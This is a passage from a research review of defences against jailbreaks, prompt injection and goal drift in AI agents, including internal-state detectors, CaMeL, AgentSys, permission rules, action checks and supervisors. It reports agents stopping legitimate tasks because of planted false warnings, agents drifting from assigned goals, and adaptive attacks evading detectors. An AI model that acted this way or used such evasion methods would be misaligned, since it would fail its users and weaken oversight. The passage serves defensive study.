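None of these studies reports testing whether training against jailbreaks or injections helps an agent keep its goal over a long task. Guo and colleagues' benchmarks include multi-turn conversations, but they measure how the model resolves a conflict, not whether an assigned goal keeps its influence over many steps. Hierarchy-following and drift resistance are only weakly correlated across models, so an improvement in one is weak evidence that the other will improve. The closest evidence of a shared fix still comes from activation capping, an edit made while the model runs.

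GPT-5-Mini would also be a poor choice for the experiment. In Menon and colleagues' simulated fund, it already followed the system prompt's goal in every run and drifted little, so it has almost no room to improve. A model such as Qwen3-235B would be more informative because it followed the system goal fairly well but drifted in several settings. Researchers could train it on IH-Challenge, which is public, and then repeat the test in which the agent inherits a record of off-goal trades. If the trained model ranked sources better but still copied the old trades, the result would suggest that inherited drift has a separate cause.

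### When caution helps the attacker

A fix for one failure can also make another worse. Hierarchy training, for example, increases the influence of any text with a privileged tag. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this makes correct tagging a security requirement. If the software around the charity's assistant mistakenly gave a supplier's email a system tag, a model with better hierarchy training might be more likely to obey the email.

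Greater caution has a similar weakness. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in documents that agents had to read during legitimate tasks. The agents should have continued, because the warnings came from an unverified outside source and the official records showed no problem. Across 51 tasks, Xiao measured how often an agent completed the normal version but not the one with the false warning. Xiao then added a system instruction that told the agents to put caution first.

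| Model | Stopped by a false warning | Stopped when told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the normal tasks with or without the extra instruction. A developer who tested only normal tasks would therefore have missed that the instruction let outsiders stop the agent almost whenever they wanted. For example, a supplier could send the charity a document with a false warning about a competitor so that the assistant withholds the competitor's payment.

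The false warning is a prompt injection, because text from an untrusted source controls what the agent does, but it succeeds when the agent refuses to act. This counts against the idea that jailbreaks and injections both work by pushing a model towards compliance. A stronger tendency to refuse should protect against jailbreaks, and against injections that ask for a harmful action, but it makes this kind of injection more effective. An agent that correctly judged the warning's authority would resist it without becoming less careful about real dangers.

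Xiao labeled the source of each record and told agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping. In 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, this remedy raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% under the cautious instruction to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. In 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The remedy also didn't reliably protect real secrets. In seven publishing tasks with confidential data, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times with the remedy and twice with its original prompt, but seven tasks are too few to show a real difference.

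The extra caution in these experiments came from a prompt, so they don't show that safety training has the same effect. Coalson and Hong's models would be worth testing next, because some of them became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Xiao found a similar sensitivity to wording in DeepSeek V4 Pro. In seven document-analysis tasks, it always stopped when the document gave a legal restriction as a forceful warning and never when it stated the same restriction as plain facts. This difference disappeared in the publishing tasks. Still, an agent that reacts more to alarming words than to the underlying risk could fall for false warnings and miss real risks that are described plainly.

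## Detectors and safeguards around the model

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and put safeguards around it that read its internal states, filter its text or restrict its actions. If jailbreaks, prompt injection and goal drift share one mechanism, some of these safeguards should protect against all three, but researchers have tested most of these safeguards against only one.

### What each account predicts

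Each of the five candidate mechanisms suggests a different safeguard. If models misjudge where text comes from, firmer boundaries between roles should help against jailbreaks, prompt injection and goal drift. The charity's assistant would then treat a planted line as part of an email, a fake system message as a user's words, and a trustee's article as information that doesn't change its goal.

If models continue whatever pattern they find, it should help to remove that pattern from the context, whether it is invented dialogues, planted text or a record of earlier orders to cheaper couriers. If the cause is a change of persona, holding the assistant character steady should be enough, for example with activation capping.

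If helpfulness outweighs restraint, repeating the rule or goal just before the agent acts should strengthen restraint. A separate checker should also work, because nobody is asking it for help. If all three failures depend on a common decision to comply, one detector that detects this decision should catch them all without new training for each.

### Detectors that read internal states

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a detector for prompt injection from a model's attention. For each attention head, they measure how the last token of the input divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

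ρ = (attention to instructions) / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the director's request, 10% to a supplier's email and the rest to formatting markers, so ρ is 0.75. If a planted line raises the email's share to 30%, ρ falls to 0.5.

One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether the data contains an injection, and a second estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only if both estimates are high, because models ignore many injections. In one task, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 attacks even with the plainest instructions. The other detectors in the comparison rejected at least 89% of those inputs, while BASIS rejected 12%. Of the 500 attacks, 1.6% got past BASIS and succeeded.

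Across six models and four tasks, the first probe had an AUROC of 1.00 and the second 0.95. The first probe's score predicted obedience much less well, with an AUROC of 0.71. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that agents often register an injection and obey it anyway. Qin and colleagues also point out that the two probes' weights are nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence of separate processes because the probes use very different numbers of attention heads. In Qwen3-8B, the first uses about ten and the second 100 to 300, so their weights could hardly align.

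BASIS needs a boundary between instructions and data, but a jailbreak has no such boundary when the harmful request is itself the user's instruction. An agent's own earlier purchases don't fit either category. Researchers could instead put the system prompt on one side of the ratio and everything after it on the other. If the second probe then predicted jailbreaks and drift without retraining, that would be good evidence of a common decision to comply.

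JBShield, a jailbreak detector, also combines two signals, flagging a prompt only if one indicates harmful content and the other indicates a jailbreak. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for some attacks on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested it with adaptive attacks, which succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. The jailbreak signal stayed high in every case, but the attacks almost always kept the harm signal below its threshold.

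Derya and Sunar then built a replacement. It measures how closely the model's state aligns with the refusal direction at three layers and five tokens, which gives a profile f of 15 numbers. It compares this profile with those of plain harmless requests and plain harmful ones:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average profile of one group, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together within it. The detector flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It caught all 164 attacks made to evade JBShield, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. New attacks aimed at this detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many search steps. But the detector missed 42% of the jailbreaks that another language model had reworded to sound natural, compared with 23% for JBShield. It would probably also miss a planted request for invoices, since an ordinary request should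 have an ordinary profile.

BASIS has the same potential weakness as JBShield, because an attacker needs to lower only one of its two scores. When attacks targeted the second probe, the share that got past BASIS and succeeded rose from 0.6% to 24%. Attacks on the first probe all failed, though the researchers tried only 50 attacks in each setting, on one model. Wen and colleagues' late-layer detector separated attacks from harmless questions with attack-like vocabulary far better than a text classifier did (AUROC 0.993 against 0.709), but it was also vulnerable to an adaptive attack, which cut the share of attacks it caught from 100% to 48%.

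In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Their attacks beat most of these defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success near zero. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that injection is still far from solved and that stronger models write more complex attacks.

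Successful evasion also matters for mechanism, because an attack that lowers a detector's score and still succeeds shows that the model can fail without the signal the detector measures. If the detector measured the decision to comply itself, an attacker couldn't lower its score without also making the model stop complying.

### Classifiers of harmful content

Developers also use separate classifiers to screen requests and answers for harmful content. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this for some of their strongest models. A classifier that screens answers can catch a phishing email regardless of what pretext the staff member used or how it affected the model's internal state.

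This protection is unlikely to extend to prompt injection or goal drift, even if all three failures share a mechanism. Neither a planted request for invoices nor an order to a cheaper courier contains anything harmful for a classifier to detect. A classifier that stops jailbreaks but not injections is therefore not evidence against a shared mechanism, because it reacts to the model's output rather than its cause.

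### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An agent can't obey a planted command if the part that chooses actions never reads it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which cannot issue instructions to the first, extracts values from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

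Suppose the director asks the charity's assistant to pay the printer's latest invoice. The program might find the email, extract the amount and pay the account on file. A line planted in the email could corrupt the amount, but it could not add a step that forwards other invoices. The tags help with corrupted values, since a policy can refuse a payment if the account number came from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary sandboxing, which might allow the agent to send email and so let an attacker leak data in a plausible message.

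Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took a more flexible approach in *AGENTSYS*. Their main agent can choose its next step as it goes, but it never reads raw tool results. Before each call, it lists the fields it needs, such as an invoice number and an amount. A temporary worker agent reads the result and returns only a structured record. If the worker proposes a further action with outside effects, a checker compares the action with the user's request without seeing the untrusted text.

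They compared several defences on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, all with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Marks around outside text | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 63.2% | 14.7% |
| Text classifier for injections (ProtectAI) | 40.6% | 6.8% |
| Permission rules (Progent) | 63.4% | 7.2% |
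| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

How much CaMeL reduces task completion seems to depend on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL requires the model to write a full program before reading any of the data, which is probably harder for a weaker model. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Adaptive attacks raised its injection rate only to 2.1%, although a text field in the returned record can still carry a planted instruction.

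AgentSys keeps the agent's context clean, which should reduce injections if the continuation account is right. Keeping workers separate was enough on its own, without the checker or any cleaning of the text, to reduce successful injections to 2.2%. But this result doesn't favour continuation over the other accounts, because removing a planted command should stop the injection whatever made the agent likely to obey it.

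Wen, Xiao and colleagues also found that early injections worked best. In undefended runs of four tool calls, an injection in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% in the second and 6% in the third. They attribute this to the agent processing the planted text again before every later step. However, an early injection also gives the agent more steps in which to act on it. Injections in the fourth and last result never succeeded, probably because no tool calls remained.

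Neither design restrains a malicious user, because both treat the user's request as trusted. If a staff member uses a pretext that works on CaMeL's planner, the planner will write a program for the phishing email. CaMeL would have this weakness even if jailbreaks and injections had the same internal cause, because it keeps outsiders' text away from the planner without changing that cause.

The effect on drift is harder to predict. CaMeL's planner writes the program before any emails arrive, so the emails can't change the goal within that task. But the charity's assistant would need many programs over a quarter, and in Arike and colleagues' portfolio test the pressure came in user messages, which CaMeL would treat as trusted input. AgentSys keeps the main agent's own earlier calls in its record, so a pattern of cheap orders could continue. AgentSys completed about 29% more of the long tasks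 than the undefended agent and 11% fewer of the short ones, but the test gave agents no rival goal to drift towards.

Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text, for example by adding a meeting requested in an email to the user's calendar. Narisetty and colleagues note that the usual solution is to ask the user for approval, and that users tire of these requests. These designs also don't prevent a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary.

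### Permission limits and action checks

A permission limit is a rule that software enforces on the agent's tools. For example, the charity's payment tool could pay only approved suppliers. It would then block a payment to any other firm, whether the agent attempted it because of a staff member's pretext, a planted line or a gradual slide towards cheaper suppliers.

A rule that blocks forbidden payments at the payment tool would work even if jailbreaks, prompt injection and goal drift had nothing in common inside the model. Its success against all three is therefore not proof of a shared mechanism. To learn about the mechanism, researchers should count how often the agent attempts the forbidden payment, because the rule can block payments without changing how often the agent attempts them.

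Permission limits also don't prevent failures that involve only permitted actions. An assistant allowed to send email can send a phishing email, and one allowed to use two couriers can drift from using the less polluting one to using the cheaper one.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security startup, tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about tools and their inputs. A language model writes these rules and can widen them during a task, so an attacker might persuade it to permit something harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced injection success from 25.8% to 4.2% on average across three AgentDojo workplaces. An attack aimed at the rule-writing model was no more successful, at 2.6%. But the researchers suspect that this attack's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. In one of the workplaces, no injection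 succeeded even without Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

An action check is broader than a fixed rule. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeAction, which uses a language model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's task. It quickly approves actions that clearly do. For the rest, it checks the screen for planted instructions, identifies what the action does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the task. If it rejects an action, it gives the reason and lets the agent try again.

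DeAction cut the success rate of prompt injections against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6% and raised the share of tasks completed during attacks from 44% to 76%. Without attacks, task completion fell slightly, from 42.9% to 40.7%. DeAction can also catch actions that go wrong without an attacker, such as opening an unrelated application, but these were harder to detect than injections. The researchers created some of the test cases by inserting harmful actions into recordings of normal work.

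DeAction therefore covers injection and some unprovoked departures from the task. Like a permission limit, it can do this even if the two have different causes, because it checks whether an action fits the task. The tests didn't include jailbreaks, and a check that starts from the user's request seems less suited to cases where the user asks for something harmful.

### Reminders and context resets

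In the AgentDojo comparison, injections succeeded slightly more often when outside text was marked. Qin and colleagues also found that separating roles or adding delimiters was unreliable. Repeating the task and adding an explicit safety statement helped more consistently, usually lowering attack success by 30 to 70 percentage points.

This apparent evidence against source misjudgement may not test that account. Ye and colleagues had found that a text's style affects its perceived role far more than its tags do, so the extra marks may not have made the boundary firmer.

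Some evidence suggests that reminders help with all three failures. A safety policy in the system prompt reduced jailbreaks in HIPO, and firm instructions to keep the goal reduced drift in Arike and colleagues' simulated fund. These results fit the idea that helpfulness competes with restraint. They also fit the common precondition, because a model that learned to follow instructions will probably follow almost any instruction better when it is repeated or made more forceful. The experiments used different reminders, so no single one has worked on all three failures.

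Resetting the context could help with inherited drift by removing the earlier behaviour that the agent copies. Handing over to a fresh agent similarly reduced copied cheating in Vaid's experiments. But Chen found that summaries can drop rules, so a reset should restore the original goal word for word.

### Supervisors trained to correct drift

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor to correct an agent while it works. They studied a milder kind of drift, in which the agent pursues a temporary subgoal at the expense of the task. In their example, an agent finds the actress it needs to answer a question, then searches for the same film three more times.

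After each step, the supervisor makes a quick estimate of whether intervening would matter. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at greater length and writes guidance for the agent. To train the quick estimate, the researchers continued runs from the same point with and without guidance, and calculated

priority = average of |score with guidance − score without guidance|

Suppose the agent scores 0.4 on its own, and 0.7 and 0.3 with two different pieces of guidance. The priority is the average size of the two changes, (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. A separate part of the training rewarded guidance that raised the score.

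On seven sets of search questions, the supervisor raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 while intervening about once per task. Without training, the supervisor added only 1.8 points. Training the same model to plan beforehand added about three points, and training it to check the answer afterwards added about two. The supervisor also added 6 to 16 points to the scores of three agents that were absent from its training.

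Some of this gain may come from the supervisor helping with the questions rather than reducing drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent it trained with, and the scores measured correct answers, not departures from the goal. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17 points, which would also happen if the stronger model were answering more of the questions itself. The experiments included no attackers, and a supervisor that reads the agent's record could itself follow an instruction planted there.

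### Predictions and results

In the table, "untested" means that the researchers who studied the safeguard did not measure its effect on that failure.

| Safeguard | Should help with | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Goal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks around outside text | All three, if models misjudge sources | Untested | Success rose from 31% to 35% | Untested |
| Clean context (AgentSys) | All three, if models continue patterns | Untested | Success fell from 31% to 0.8% | Untested |
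| Activation capping | All three, if the persona changes | Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% | Untested | Helped in conversations; untested in agents |
| Repeated rule, task or goal | All three, if helpfulness outweighs restraint | A safety policy reduced harmful answers | Success fell from 31% to 15% | A firm goal prompt reduced drift |
| Internal-state detectors | All three, if they share a decision to comply | Adaptive attacks succeeded 46% of the time against JBShield and 7% against its replacement | Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 24% of the time against BASIS | Untested |
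| Content classifiers | Jailbreaks only, under any account | In use at major developers | Untested on ordinary commands | Untested |
| CaMeL | Injection, under any account | Untested | Success fell from 31% to 0% | Untested |
| Permission rules (Progent) | Forbidden actions in all three, under any account | Untested | Success fell from 26% to 4% | Untested |
| Action checks (DeAction) | Injection and drift, under any account | Untested | Success fell from 60% to 6% | Caught some off-task actions |
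| Trained supervisor | Drift, under any account | Untested | Untested | Search scores rose by 6.7 points |
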